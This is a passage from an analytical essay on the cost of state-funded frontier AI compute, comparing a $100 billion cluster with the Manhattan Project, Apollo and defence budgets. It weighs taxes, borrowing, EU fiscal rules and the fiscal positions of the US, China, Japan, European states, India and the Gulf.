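American technology companies now spend far more on AI infrastructure than either project's peak-year share would provide. In October 2026, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put the year's planned capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, and each is on course to spend more this year than the $122 billion that corresponds to the Manhattan Project's peak. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*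 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total could reach $828 billion with SpaceX included, and compares this with the roughly $1 trillion that the United States spends on defence.

In February, Fortune (2026) reported an estimate of $646 billion for the largest cloud companies, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. That implies an economy of about $32 trillion, so the four companies' latest plans come to about 2.3 per cent. This is nearly six times the Manhattan Project's share and almost three times NASA's. (Measured against the inflation-adjusted cost of the whole Manhattan Project, the same spending would be 20 times as large.)

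Some of this money goes abroad or has little to do with AI. Epoch AI assumes that about 70 per cent of the big companies' capital expenditure is in the United States, and about a third of Amazon's in the third quarter was outside its cloud business. Without the foreign spending and Amazon's non-cloud spending, the four companies' capital expenditure would still be about 1.4 per cent of GDP.

The Manhattan Project and Apollo were unusual because taxpayers covered the whole cost. Private investment booms often reach that size. Torsten Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, notes that American spending on telecoms networks peaked at 1.2 per cent of GDP in 2000, and spending on housing at 6.6 per cent in 2005. Forecasters expect the largest cloud companies to spend roughly 3 per cent of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029.

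The companies are finding it harder to fund their investment from their own earnings. In the third quarter, four of the five that Quiroz-Gutierrez counts spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in. But most of what they build is for serving customers, and a government that only wanted to train models could largely avoid that expense. Matching Anthropic's research computing would cost an estimated $15 billion to $25 billion a year. That is less than 0.1 per cent of US GDP, and less than a fifth of the Manhattan Project's peak share. The American economy could clearly afford that, though the same share of a smaller economy would raise much less money.

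### How far the comparison holds

The political conditions of the 1940s would be hard to repeat. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking about the Manhattan Project, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it while knowing almost nothing about the work. The project was also small compared with the rest of the war effort. Brookings estimates that it had cost $20 billion in 1996 dollars by August 1945, while the army's tanks cost $64 billion.

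Apollo is therefore better evidence of what voters will accept in peacetime, but the spending did not last. NASA's spending fell by more than a third between 1966 and 1970. Its 1973 budget proposal stated that Apollo's objectives had been met and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." The United States has not spent as much on returning to the Moon. Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, puts Apollo's cost up to the first landing at $290 billion in 2025 dollars and expects Artemis, the current Moon programme, to reach its first landing for about $105 billion.

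The Manhattan Project and Apollo could wind down because each had a clear goal that everyone could see it had reached. A frontier AI programme has no such endpoint, because each model it trains soon falls behind newer ones.

Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* puts American spending on nuclear weapons over that period at nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, about 250 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. The cost of keeping the arsenal is a closer comparison than the cost of the first bombs for a state that wants to stay at the frontier of AI.

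AI equipment also has a shorter life than much of what the Manhattan Project built. The project's facilities were still part of the federal energy programme when Congress reorganised it three decades later. Google told investors that about 65 per cent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. It expects to use the servers and networking equipment for six years, while data centres last between seven and 40. With the same split, the owner of a $100 billion cluster would have to spend about $11 billion a year to replace its servers and networking equipment, and more if competition forced it to replace chips sooner.

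A state could, however, recover some of its money, because businesses pay to use AI, whereas the government was the only customer for atomic bombs and Moon landings. Google's cloud division brought in $20 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had $462 billion of orders still to fill, according to Fortune (2026), although not all of that was for AI. But a government would have to compete with private developers for those customers, as well as for chips and engineers.

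The Congressional Research Service described a similar difficulty when it compared the two projects with federal energy research after the oil crises of the 1970s. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either the bomb or the Moon landings, and is generally considered less successful. It had several aims that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell on the open market. In 1980, for example, Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that private companies considered too risky. The corporation closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

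A model built only for the armed forces would avoid that problem, because the state would be its own customer, as it was for the bomb. But the French council wanted Europe to have an alternative to American services, which would work only if businesses chose the public model over private ones that improve every few months.

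## What makes a state able to pay: taxes, borrowing and other budgets

Two countries with the same GDP can differ greatly in how much their governments can spend. Suppose each has a GDP of $1 trillion, but one government collects 15 per cent of it in tax and the other 40 per cent. Paying $50 billion a year to build a $100 billion cluster would take a third of the first government's tax revenue and an eighth of the second's. Gaps this wide are normal; Besley and Persson (2014), in *Why do developing countries tax so little?*, put taxes at 10 to 20 per cent of GDP in low-income countries and about 40 per cent in high-income ones.

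### Fiscal capacity and fiscal space

Fiscal capacity is a state's ability to raise money through taxes and borrowing and to direct it to a chosen purpose. Economists often use the term only for taxes, to mean the most a government could collect with its present tax system and powers of enforcement. In *The Origins of State Capacity*, Besley and Persson argue that governments build this capacity slowly, so what a state can tax today depends on what earlier governments invested. In their model, governments invest more when politics is stable and when all citizens share a need, such as fighting a war against another country. They cite the historian Patrick O'Brien, who attributed nearly three centuries of British naval dominance to Britain's superior ability to raise taxes. A computing cluster takes far less time to build than a tax system, so a government that wants a cluster soon must rely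 on the fiscal capacity it already has.

Fiscal space is the extra spending a government can take on without endangering its access to credit or breaking its own budget rules. The IMF's *Assessing Fiscal Space* (2016) leaves out the budget rules and defines it as room to spend more, or tax less, while debt stays sustainable and lenders stay willing. That room depends on how much the state owes, where its debt is heading and how much it will soon have to refinance. The IMF (2018) counts only room beyond existing plans, so a government that has already promised its spare borrowing to the armed forces has none left for AI. A rich country with high taxes and heavy debts can have high fiscal capacity but hardly any fiscal space.

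A large economy can also have a small budget. The European Union does, because its member states control most of the public money. Hennen and Biegon (2026), in *Europe’s €2 Trillion Budget Buys Less Investment, Not More*, calculate that from 2028 the money the EU itself can spend, including special funds outside the main budget, will fall from 1.43 to 1.28 per cent of national income. The lower share is about €240 billion a year at the present size of the EU economy. Building the cluster would cost less than 0.3 per cent of the EU's GDP each year, but nearly a fifth of the EU's own budget.

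Company wealth is harder still for a treasury to use. The US government could use the money that American technology companies spend on data centres only by taxing the companies, directing their spending or making a deal with them. If it taxed them $50 billion a year to build a public cluster, and they cut their own construction by the same amount, the country would have no more computing power than before.

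### New taxes

A permanent tax suits a frontier programme better than a loan, because the state has to keep replacing chips for as long as the programme lasts. Raising $50 billion a year would take an extra 5% of GDP in tax in a $1 trillion economy and 1% in a $5 trillion economy. A research programme the size of Anthropic's, at $15 billion to $25 billion a year, would take 0.3% to 0.5% in the larger economy. Rich countries could collect that much, but their legislatures might not vote for it, because taxpayers would notice the cost long before they saw a model.

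Poorer countries have less revenue and have already committed a larger share of it to lenders. Interest takes up more than 15 per cent of tax revenue in low-income countries, according to *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, an IMF article by Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026).

Taxes are also poorly suited to paying for construction. A tax increase large enough to raise $50 billion a year during the two years of construction would raise far more than the finished cluster needs afterwards. Governments usually borrow to cover such a peak in spending.

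### New debt

A government that borrows $100 billion at 4 per cent pays $4 billion a year in interest, which many governments could afford. But if it spends the money on chips that last four or five years, the chips lose $20 billion to $25 billion in value each year. Together, the interest and the lost value cost $24 billion to $29 billion a year, about six or seven times the interest alone.

Governments routinely borrow to build roads, and the same loan makes much more sense for a road. The table compares the two, assuming that each asset loses value evenly and that the state pays off the loan in equal yearly amounts by the time the asset wears out.

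| $100 billion borrowed at 4% | Chips that last 4 years | Chips that last 5 years | Road that lasts 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in the first year | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| Loss of value each year | $25 billion | $20 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Yearly payment that clears the loan in time | $27.5 billion | $22.5 billion | $5.8 billion |

People who drive on a road in its twentieth year can help pay for it. If a state repaid a loan for chips over 30 years, taxpayers in the twentieth year would be paying for machines it had scrapped 15 years earlier, and the state would also have had to buy replacements. A state that borrowed $100 billion for a new cluster every five years and repaid none of the principal would have one working cluster soon after the tenth year, owe $300 billion and pay $12 billion a year in interest.

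The example overstates the loss of value a little, because chips are only part of a cluster. If servers and networking make up 65 per cent of the cost, as they do in Google's technical infrastructure spending, and the buildings and power supply last 25 years, the loss falls to between $14 billion and $18 billion a year. A government could reasonably finance the buildings as it would a road. The knowledge that engineers gain from the work may also outlast the chips. If AI makes the whole economy grow faster, tax revenue will rise, but a state can share in that growth without owning the cluster that trained the model.

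Borrowing has also become more expensive for governments. Dabla-Norris and Valdes report that the average yield on ten-year bonds in the G7 countries rose by more than a percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. They list faster expected growth linked to AI as one cause, so expectations about AI are already raising governments' borrowing costs before any extra tax revenue has arrived. They expect US interest payments to reach 5.7 per cent of GDP in 2031, double the share before the pandemic and about as much as the country will spend on Social Security.

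An extra percentage point on the cluster's own loan would cost only $1 billion a year, but higher interest rates on the rest of the state's debt could cost more. Dabla-Norris and Valdes find that interest rates react more strongly to budget news when a government already owes a lot. If a state with $3 trillion of debt alarmed its lenders enough to add a tenth of a percentage point to its borrowing costs, it would eventually pay $3 billion more a year, nearly as much as the interest on the cluster. According to the IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (2026), global public debt was just under 94 per cent of GDP in 2025 and is projected to reach 100 per cent by 2029.

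Budget rules can stop a government from spending money that lenders would still provide. EU countries are supposed to keep deficits below 3 per cent of GDP and debt below 60 per cent, and each has an agreed limit on how fast its spending may grow. That limit includes purchases but excludes interest, so the $100 billion purchase would count against it but the $4 billion a year in interest would not. According to the European Commission's *2026 European Semester* (2026), ten member states, including France, Italy and Poland, were under the EU's excessive deficit procedure in June 2026, though the Commission recommended releasing Malta.

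### Money from other programmes

A government can pay for training without new taxes or debt by spending less on something else, but most spending goes to programmes that are hard to cut. Social protection, which includes pensions, makes up around 40 per cent of government spending in the EU, according to *Europe’s Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Heimberger, 2026). Rodrigo Valdes, the head of the IMF's fiscal department, said that defence, ageing populations and climate change are all adding to the demands on budgets (Xinhua, *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges*, 2026).

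Valdes also reported that governments had so far spent an average of about 0.5 per cent of GDP on subsidies and tax cuts to hold down prices during the oil shock of 2026, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share of GDP in its peak year. Most governments could evidently find a sum of that relative size at short notice, although cheaper fuel reaches voters within days, while a frontier model would take years.

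### Gross and net cost

The figures so far are gross costs, before any income. Renting out part of the cluster or charging for access to models would lower the net cost. If a state repays the $100 billion over five years and spends a further $2.3 billion a year on running the site, its gross cost is about $25 billion a year. If it keeps half the capacity for its own research and rents out the rest at cost, tenants pay $12.5 billion a year and the net cost falls by half. If tenants pay twice the cost, roughly the ratio of rental to ownership costs in Cottier and colleagues' estimates, their rent covers the full gross cost.

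Such customers exist, since Anthropic rents computing capacity on a large scale and earns billions from its models. A state with its own model could also save what its ministries would otherwise pay foreign suppliers.

A treasury cannot count on the price, however. Cottier and colleagues' comparison used models released up to 2023, and the rent for any given chip tends to fall as better ones come on sale. The largest technology companies are adding capacity worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year and will be looking for tenants too. If they build too much, rents will fall, but the state's loan will stay the same size. At half the cost price, the tenants in the example would pay only about $6 billion a year, and the net cost would be $19 billion. The state would also have to turn tenants away whenever it needed the whole cluster for a final run. Selling access to a model might bring in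 more, but only if customers preferred it to Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

Even a state with good sales prospects has to find the gross sum first, because it must pay for construction before it receives any rent. The EU's spending limit offers little help, since it does not let governments deduct income from sales. Net cost is a good guide to whether a programme is worth having, but a government should ask parliament or lenders for the gross amount.

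### How defence moved the limits

Budget rules and spending habits can change quickly when governments feel threatened. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, NATO members pledged to raise defence spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035, replacing a target of 2 per cent. They are to spend at least 3.5 per cent of GDP on core military needs and up to 1.5 per cent on related purposes, which include protecting infrastructure, defending networks and "unleash[ing] innovation" (NATO, 2025).

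European NATO members and Canada spent close to $139 billion more on defence in 2025 than in 2024, according to NATO (2026). That increase would have paid for the $100 billion cluster, but it was spread across about thirty countries, each buying for its own forces.

Germany went further and changed its constitution. Its debt brake, introduced in 2009, tightly limits government borrowing. Since March 2025, security spending above 1 per cent of GDP has been exempt, with no upper limit on borrowing for it. Oppenhoff (2025), a law firm, put the threshold at about €43 billion. A strong sense of threat made the change possible, but it still needed a two-thirds majority, and it passed by 512 votes to 206. According to OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, its supporters had to negotiate with the Greens to get the votes. They also held the vote before the newly elected parliament convened.

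The EU loosened its spending rules in the same month. The European Commission's *Accommodating increased defence expenditure within the Stability and Growth Pact* (2025) invited member states to use an existing "national escape clause", which lets a country exceed its spending limit in exceptional circumstances. For four years from 2025, a government may spend up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year above its agreed path if the money goes on defence. By Heimberger's count, eighteen countries had activated the clause by October 2026, and Teraz.sk's *EÚ schválila Taliansku doložku pre investície do obrany a energetiky* (2026) reported the approval of Italy's request in November. France, whose advisory council made the most direct case for public frontier AI, has not activated the clause.

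None of this changed the limits that lenders set. On the day the EU approved Italy's request, the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, warned that investors were demanding a larger premium to lend to heavily indebted members and called obeying the budget rules "imperative", according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of fiscal peril as defence spending climbs* (2026).

### Whether AI spending could qualify

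Some AI spending clearly belongs in a defence budget. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, argues that European allies must be able to use military AI without the United States, and need advanced models in particular. NATO's core category of defence spending includes research and development, even when it produces no equipment. But if a project has both military and civilian uses, only the military part counts, and only if someone can identify or estimate it. If the armed forces used a tenth of a national cluster, about a tenth of its cost would qualify.

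The 1.5 per cent category is looser. The Atlantic Council's *NATO needs to define the substance of its 1.5 percent pledge* suggests considering internet data centres for inclusion, while the Heritage Foundation's *NATO’s 1.5 Percent Infrastructure Target* warns against creative accounting. Counting data centres would not help a finance ministry much, because NATO's target is a promise to spend and provides no money or permission to borrow. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) expected 17 members to meet the guideline in 2026, so those members have little need of an AI cluster to meet it.

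Germany's exemption permits borrowing for more than defence. The text published by Legislationline (2025) also covers civil protection, the intelligence services, the protection of information technology systems and help for states under unlawful attack. A model that finds weaknesses in government networks, as Anthropic's Mythos 5 might, could plausibly qualify. A general-purpose model for German industry would be much less likely to qualify.

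The EU clause is stricter because it follows the official statistical category for defence. That category includes defence research, according to Eunews (2025), but not civilian computing. Eunews (2026) reported that in February 2026 the EU let Austria use the clause on condition that it spent the extra money only on defence.

Four months later, after the war in Iran pushed up energy prices, the Commission proposed to widen the clause. Governments would be able to use part of their allowance, up to 0.3 per cent of GDP a year, to reduce their dependence on imported fossil fuels, which the Commission reasoned would also contribute to Europe's security. Sorgi (2026), in *Brussels waives electric vehicle subsidies from EU spending rules*, found that this broad new category included electric cars, cycling lanes and train stations.

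A government could make the same argument about dependence on American AI, and its best evidence would be the suspension of June 2026. The clause requires exceptional circumstances outside the country's control that have a major impact on its public finances, and the suspension was too short to have had such an impact. For defence, however, the Commission accepted the cost of planned rearmament as the impact, and a state could try to make the same case for its planned AI spending.

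It would meet resistance. Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises fiscal flexibility* reports that Pieter Hasekamp, who chairs the EU's independent fiscal board, called the energy extension a "bad signal" that weakened the credibility of the rules. *Dilemmas for the EU in deficit-financing of defence expenditure* (Pench, 2025) called the original exemption's 1.5 per cent cap legally questionable.

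An AI extension on the same terms would also be small. Energy spending comes out of the same 1.5 per cent of GDP as defence, so any AI spending would leave less for weapons. A country with an economy of €600 billion has a total allowance of €9 billion a year, of which AI could receive €1.8 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. Even in Germany, 0.3 per cent would be about €13 billion, roughly enough for a third of a gigawatt.

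The clause also expires after 2028 unless the EU extends it. A later delivery can still count if the government signed the contract in time, so a state could order its first cluster under the exemption and receive it afterwards. But it would have to replace the chips four or five years later from its ordinary budget, when Heimberger expects the cost of rearmament to put pressure on pensions and social spending.

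## A hundred-billion-dollar cluster set against each state's economy and defence budget

A $100 billion cluster would cost the United States 0.3 per cent of a year's GDP, Britain 2.3 per cent and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) 15 per cent. Of the ten states in the table below, only the United States and China could pay for one with the kind of budget change governments make in ordinary years. The EU's members could too, if they paid together. Germany, Japan, Britain, France, India and South Korea could each buy one cluster by giving it the priority governments usually reserve for war or rearmament, but India and South Korea could not do so every year.

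The GDP figures are IMF estimates for 2026 at market exchange rates. Revenue, debt and budget balances are projections for the same year from the IMF's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2026, and in most cases include regional and local government. Defence spending is for 2025 and comes from SIPRI (2026), a Swedish institute that tracks military budgets. The last two columns show what each state would spend per year if it matched the share of GDP that the United States spent on the Manhattan Project or Apollo in their peak years (0.4 per cent), or on NASA as a whole in its peak year (0.8 per cent).

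| | GDP ($ trillion) | Revenue ($ billion) | Debt (% of GDP) | Budget balance (% of GDP) | Defence ($ billion) | $100 billion as % of GDP | $100 billion as % of revenue | $100 billion as % of defence | 0.4% of GDP ($ billion) | 0.8% of GDP ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 32.6 | 9,920 | 126 | −7.5 | 954 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 10 | 131 | 261 |
| EU, all members | 22.8 | 10,700 | 88 | −3.3 | 450 | 0.44 | 0.9 | 22 | 91 | 182 |
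| China | 21.5 | 5,320 | 107 | −8.2 | 336 | 0.46 | 1.9 | 30 | 86 | 172 |
| Germany | 5.5 | 2,620 | 65 | −3.8 | 114 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 88 | 22 | 44 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 1,550 | 204 | −2.0 | 62 | 2.3 | 6.5 | 161 | 17 | 35 |
| United Kingdom | 4.3 | 1,710 | 104 | −3.9 | 89 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 112 | 17 | 34 |
| India | 4.1 | 860 | 83 | −7.4 | 92 | 2.5 | 11.6 | 109 | 16 | 32 |
| France | 3.6 | 1,860 | 118 | −4.9 | 68 | 2.8 | 5.4 | 147 | 14 | 28 |
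| South Korea | 2.2 | 530 | 54 | −1.5 | 48 | 4.5 | 18.7 | 209 | 9 | 18 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1.3 | 310 | 32 | −3.5 | 83 | 7.4 | 32 | 120 | 5 | 11 |
| UAE | 0.7 | 180 | 31 | +4.9 | no figure | 15 | 55 | no figure | 3 | 5 |

The EU row is partly an estimate. The IMF's ratios cover only the euro area, so the revenue figure assumes the other EU members tax at the same rate. The defence figure is SIPRI's $559 billion for European NATO members minus Britain and Norway, which leaves out the few EU countries outside NATO. SIPRI has no figure for the UAE.

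### One cluster, or one every year

A government that buys a single $100 billion cluster and spreads the cost over three years pays about $33 billion a year. If it adds another $100 billion of capacity every year, it pays three times as much annually for as long as it keeps buying.

Even spread over three years, the cluster would cost $33 billion a year, more than any government added to its military spending in 2025. The largest increases that year, adjusted for inflation, were about $23 billion in China and $22 billion in Germany, according to SIPRI. Funding the cluster from existing defence budgets would take 70 per cent of South Korea's budget in each of the three years, more than half of Japan's and more than a third of Britain's.

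Sorting the states requires cut-offs, and any choice is partly arbitrary. A reasonable limit for a normal budget change is 0.5 per cent of GDP a year, about what governments spent on average to hold down fuel prices in the oil shock of 2026. According to the IMF, governments together borrowed about 5 per cent of world GDP in 2025, so a change of this size would raise a typical deficit by a tenth.

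The limit used here for wartime priority is 2.5 per cent of GDP a year, the share of world GDP spent on armed forces in 2025. A state that spent more would in effect be paying for a second set of armed forces.

| Yearly cost as a share of GDP | $100 billion once, over three years | $100 billion every year |
|---|---|---|
| Normal budget change (up to 0.5%) | United States 0.10%, EU 0.15%, China 0.15% | United States 0.31%, EU 0.44%, China 0.46% |
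| Wartime priority (0.5–2.5%) | Germany 0.6%, Japan 0.8%, United Kingdom 0.8%, India 0.8%, France 0.9%, South Korea 1.5%, Saudi Arabia 2.5% | Germany 1.8%, Japan 2.3%, United Kingdom 2.3%, India 2.5% |
| Beyond reach (over 2.5%) | UAE 5.0% | France 2.8%, South Korea 4.5%, Saudi Arabia 7.4%, UAE 15% |

The top group is fairly stable: if the lower limit fell to 0.4 per cent, China and the EU would need wartime priority to pay every year, but all three could still buy one cluster as a normal budget change. Raising the limit matters more for the middle of the table. At 1 per cent, Germany, Japan, Britain, India and France could all buy one cluster as a normal budget change. For comparison, Rodrigo Valdes of the IMF told Xinhua that governments which shield consumers completely from higher oil prices could end up paying 1 to 1.5 per cent of GDP. No plausible limit would let Germany pay every year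 on the same terms as China, because the cost relative to GDP is four times as large for Germany.

The upper limit is less firm. At 2 per cent, Japan, Britain and India could no longer pay for a cluster every year, and Saudi Arabia could not buy even one. At 3 per cent, France could pay for one every year. Countries at war spend far more. In 2025, Russia spent 7.5 per cent of GDP on its military and Ukraine spent 40 per cent. At Russia's level, every state in the table except the UAE could pay $100 billion a year, although voters seem unlikely to accept spending that much on computers.

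Using government revenue instead of GDP changes the order. Spending $100 billion a year would take 5.4 per cent of France's revenue but 11.6 per cent of India's. The average government spends 6.9 per cent of its budget on its armed forces, and if that share is the upper limit, France could afford the cluster and India could not. Revenue is the better guide for these two countries because it measures the money their governments control.

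Medium-sized states do better in the table's last two columns. At NASA's peak share, Germany, Japan and Britain could each raise the $33 billion a year for one cluster, and India would fall just short. At half that share, the four could each raise $16 billion to $22 billion a year, within the estimated $15 billion to $25 billion cost of matching Anthropic's current research computing. That money would rent computing power or cover the yearly wear on machines, but it would not buy a $100 billion cluster outright.

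### The United States

For the United States, $100 billion is small by every measure in the table. It is a tenth of the defence budget, and that budget changes by similar amounts. Military spending fell by about $77 billion in 2025, after inflation, mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine that year. From 2022 to 2025, Congress set aside $127 billion for Ukraine through the Defense Department, more than the price of a cluster, but the department had paid out only $65.1 billion of it by the end of 2025.

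The budget as a whole is in much worse condition. In April, the IMF forecast a 2026 deficit of 7.5 per cent of GDP. *IMF警告：发达经济体赤字创2021年来新高，财政整顿迫在眉睫* (李, 2026) reports that the forecast had risen to 8.5 per cent by October. The increase is about $325 billion, more than the cost of three clusters. Forecasts of the federal deficit alone are lower, at around 6 per cent, because the IMF also counts state and local borrowing.

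Interest is an even larger expense. The difference between the IMF's deficit figures with and without interest implies that American governments will pay about 3.8 per cent of GDP in net interest in 2026, or $1.24 trillion. A $100 billion cluster would cost about as much as one month of those payments.

Almost any single programme looks cheap next to these figures, which is partly how the deficit became so large. Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, said in October that the United States could not grow its way out of its debt without changing taxes or spending (Lawder and Shalal, 2026, *IMF calls for US to cut deficits amid bond woes*). The IMF sees no plan to reduce the debt, even though the economy is near full capacity, when governments can most easily borrow less. It also finds that Treasury bonds are losing the premium investors used to pay for their safety.

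On a debt of about $41 trillion, an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest would eventually cost $41 billion a year, more than the yearly cost of buying one cluster over three years. But the cluster itself would be unlikely to cause such a rise. Spending $100 billion a year for five years would add about 1.5 percentage points of GDP to the debt, which the IMF already expects to rise by 16 points by 2031. The United States could therefore pay in either case, but whether it did would depend on Congress.

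### China and the choice of exchange rate

China's result depends on how its economy is measured. Its GDP is $11.2 trillion smaller than America's at market exchange rates. But it is 11.7 trillion international dollars larger at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower price of most things in China, according to Statistics Times' *Projected world GDP ranking* (2026). An international dollar buys in any country what a US dollar buys in the United States. China's GDP is about 44 trillion international dollars, roughly twice its size at market rates.

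A cluster that costs $100 billion in America would take 0.46 per cent of China's GDP if China had to pay the full dollar price for everything. If it cost half as much to build in China, it would take 0.23 per cent, less than the American share.

A cluster contains both kinds of goods, so neither figure is quite right. Nvidia sells its chips for dollars, and low Chinese wages don't reduce the price. Chinese builders and power companies charge Chinese prices. Suppose again that servers and networking equipment make up 65 per cent of the cost, and that China imports all of them. If the other 35 per cent costs half as much as in America, the total falls to about $82 billion, or 0.38 per cent of GDP.

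China could pay for Chinese-made chips in yuan, but the cluster would not necessarily cost less. Purchasing power parity reflects the prices of haircuts and rents as well as electronics, so it is a poor guide to the cost of making an advanced processor. Chips at half the price also save nothing if each does half the work. For a cluster built today, the market exchange rate is the safer measure of hardware cost, and at that rate the cost is still within the limit for a normal change to China's budget.

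China's fiscal position is weaker than the size of its economy suggests. Government revenue has fallen from 28.7 per cent of GDP in 2017 to 24.7 per cent in 2026, while debt has risen from 54 to 107 per cent. The true deficit is probably larger than the published 8.2 per cent of GDP, which leaves out much infrastructure spending that local governments finance through land sales and special companies. The IMF notes that its published figures cover a narrower part of government than its staff estimates do.

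The same arrangements also give Beijing ways to pay for a project outside the official budget. China's net interest payments are only about 1.2 per cent of GDP, a third of the American share. The IMF attributes part of the wider deficit to spending meant to support weak demand at home. Building data centres could serve that purpose, although buying foreign chips would not. China could probably pay every year, but with less margin than the United States.

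### Japan

Japan has by far the highest debt in the table, at 204 per cent of GDP, and one of the smallest deficits. Its net interest bill in 2026 is only about 0.3 per cent of GDP. The government borrows in yen, mostly from Japanese banks, insurers and the central bank, and much of its debt dates from years when interest rates were close to zero. It also owns large financial assets, and the IMF puts its debt net of these at 134 per cent of GDP.

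If Japan borrowed the full price of one cluster, its debt-to-GDP ratio would rise by 2.3 percentage points. The IMF expects that ratio to fall by nearly 12 points between 2026 and 2031 as the economy grows, so the borrowing would slow the decline but not reverse it.

Japan's cheap borrowing will not last, however, because as old bonds mature, the government has to replace them with new ones at higher rates. The IMF's projections imply that Japan's net interest bill will grow from 0.3 to 1.7 per cent of GDP by 2031. At the present size of the economy, the increase is worth about $61 billion a year, which Japan would have to find on top of the $100 billion if it bought that much computing every year.

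Japan spent 1.4 per cent of GDP on its armed forces in 2025, its highest share since 1958, after years of rearmament prompted by China and North Korea. A new cluster every year would cost 2.3 per cent of GDP. Japan could buy one, but paying for one every year would require a bigger change in its priorities than its current military build-up.

### Germany, Britain, France and South Korea

Germany is the strongest of the medium-sized states. Its debt is 65 per cent of GDP, and it is already raising military spending quickly, from 2.3 per cent of GDP in 2025 to a promised 3.5 per cent in 2029. That increase is worth about $66 billion a year. One cluster bought over three years would cost half as much per year, which a government able to fund the military increase could also afford.

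But Germany would have to do so on top of rearmament. The IMF assumes that Germany will use most of the borrowing room it created by loosening its debt brake, and forecasts that the deficit will rise to 4.2 per cent of GDP in 2027 even without an AI programme. Buying a cluster would push the deficit close to 5 per cent.

Britain has almost the same GDP as Japan, but its government already plans to spend years reducing its deficit. The IMF expects the deficit to fall from 3.9 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 1.6 per cent in 2031, mostly because revenue will rise. That improvement is worth about $98 billion a year at the present size of the economy, so spending $100 billion a year on computing would cancel it. Britain's military spending fell by 2 per cent in 2025 despite the war in Ukraine and pressure from NATO, so the government has shown little sign yet that it would make an exception for spending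 on this scale.

France has the opposite problem from India. The state already collects 52 per cent of GDP, the highest share in the table, and would struggle to raise taxes further. The IMF put France's 2026 deficit at 4.9 per cent of GDP in April and at 5.4 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *IMF Data Show U.S. and France Face Fiscal Strain* (2026). EU rules require France to improve its underlying balance by at least 0.5 per cent of GDP a year. One cluster would cost 0.9 per cent of GDP a year for three years, and borrowing that money would widen the deficit by nearly twice the required annual improvement. France has enough revenue to pay for a cluster by cutting other programmes, but it is badly placed to borrow for one.

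South Korea could borrow more easily, enough to manage one cluster but not a series of them. Its debt is only 54 per cent of GDP and its net interest bill is close to zero. Borrowing $100 billion would raise its debt to 59 per cent of GDP, still below Germany's. But because its economy is relatively small, borrowing $100 billion a year for five years would add about 22 percentage points, and each year's spending would equal nearly a fifth of government revenue.

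### India

India's economy is nearly as large as Britain's, but its government collects half as much revenue. Spread across more than 1.4 billion people, that revenue comes to about $600 a head, compared with about $24,000 in Britain. Spending on chips therefore competes with much more basic needs.

Much of that revenue is also committed before ministers decide how to spend it. India's net interest bill is about 5.5 per cent of GDP, the largest share in the table, and takes more than a quarter of government revenue, leaving about $640 billion. Spending $100 billion a year would take nearly a sixth of the remainder, more than the central and state governments together could plausibly free up.

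India's military spending after it fought Pakistan in May 2025 gives some idea of how much a government might spend on a cluster if it treated it as a wartime priority. India raised that year's spending on military aircraft to 50 per cent above the original budget, but its total military spending rose by only 8.9 per cent, or roughly $7.5 billion. A $100 billion cluster bought over three years would need more than four times that increase each year.

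India is the world's third-largest economy at purchasing power parity, but this helps little with a purchase made up mostly of imported chips. India could just about afford a single cluster, but it would run a deficit of more than 8 per cent of GDP. It could not afford a new one every year, even though it narrowly passes the test based on GDP.

### The Gulf states

The UAE could almost pay for a cluster from three years of forecast budget surpluses, with no new taxes or borrowing, even though it comes last in the table on almost every measure of size and fails a test based on GDP. The IMF expects surpluses of 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 per cent of GDP in 2026, 2027 and 2028, which add up to about $95 billion at the present size of the economy.

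Norway is an even stronger example. Its economy is slightly smaller than the UAE's, but its government owns financial assets worth about $1.07 trillion more than it owes, and its expected surplus in 2026 is about $66 billion. It could pay for a cluster with a year and a half of that surplus. GDP leaves out what such states have saved from past oil and gas income, because it measures only what a country produces in a year.

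The largest Gulf state funds, including Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, each manage hundreds of billions of dollars. But a fund that spends $100 billion on chips has to sell something else or give up another investment. If that money would otherwise have earned 5 per cent a year, the state loses $5 billion in annual income, and the chips also lose value as they age. A fund cannot quickly sell unfinished buildings or stakes in local companies, and its managers may refuse to buy a cluster that does not promise a return.

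Saudi Arabia has less to spare than the UAE because it runs a deficit of 3.5 per cent of GDP. Buying one cluster from the budget would raise the deficit to about 6 per cent. But its debt is low, at 32 per cent of GDP, and it has sustained higher military spending before. That spending fell from 9.2 per cent of GDP in 2016 to 6.5 per cent in 2025, a larger change than the yearly cost of the cluster. Both Gulf states could therefore buy one, the UAE more easily than a comparison with GDP implies. Neither could keep paying $100 billion a year from its budget, because that would take more than half of the UAE's revenue and almost a third of Saudi Arabia's. A state fund would shrink every year that it covered the difference.

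### The European Union

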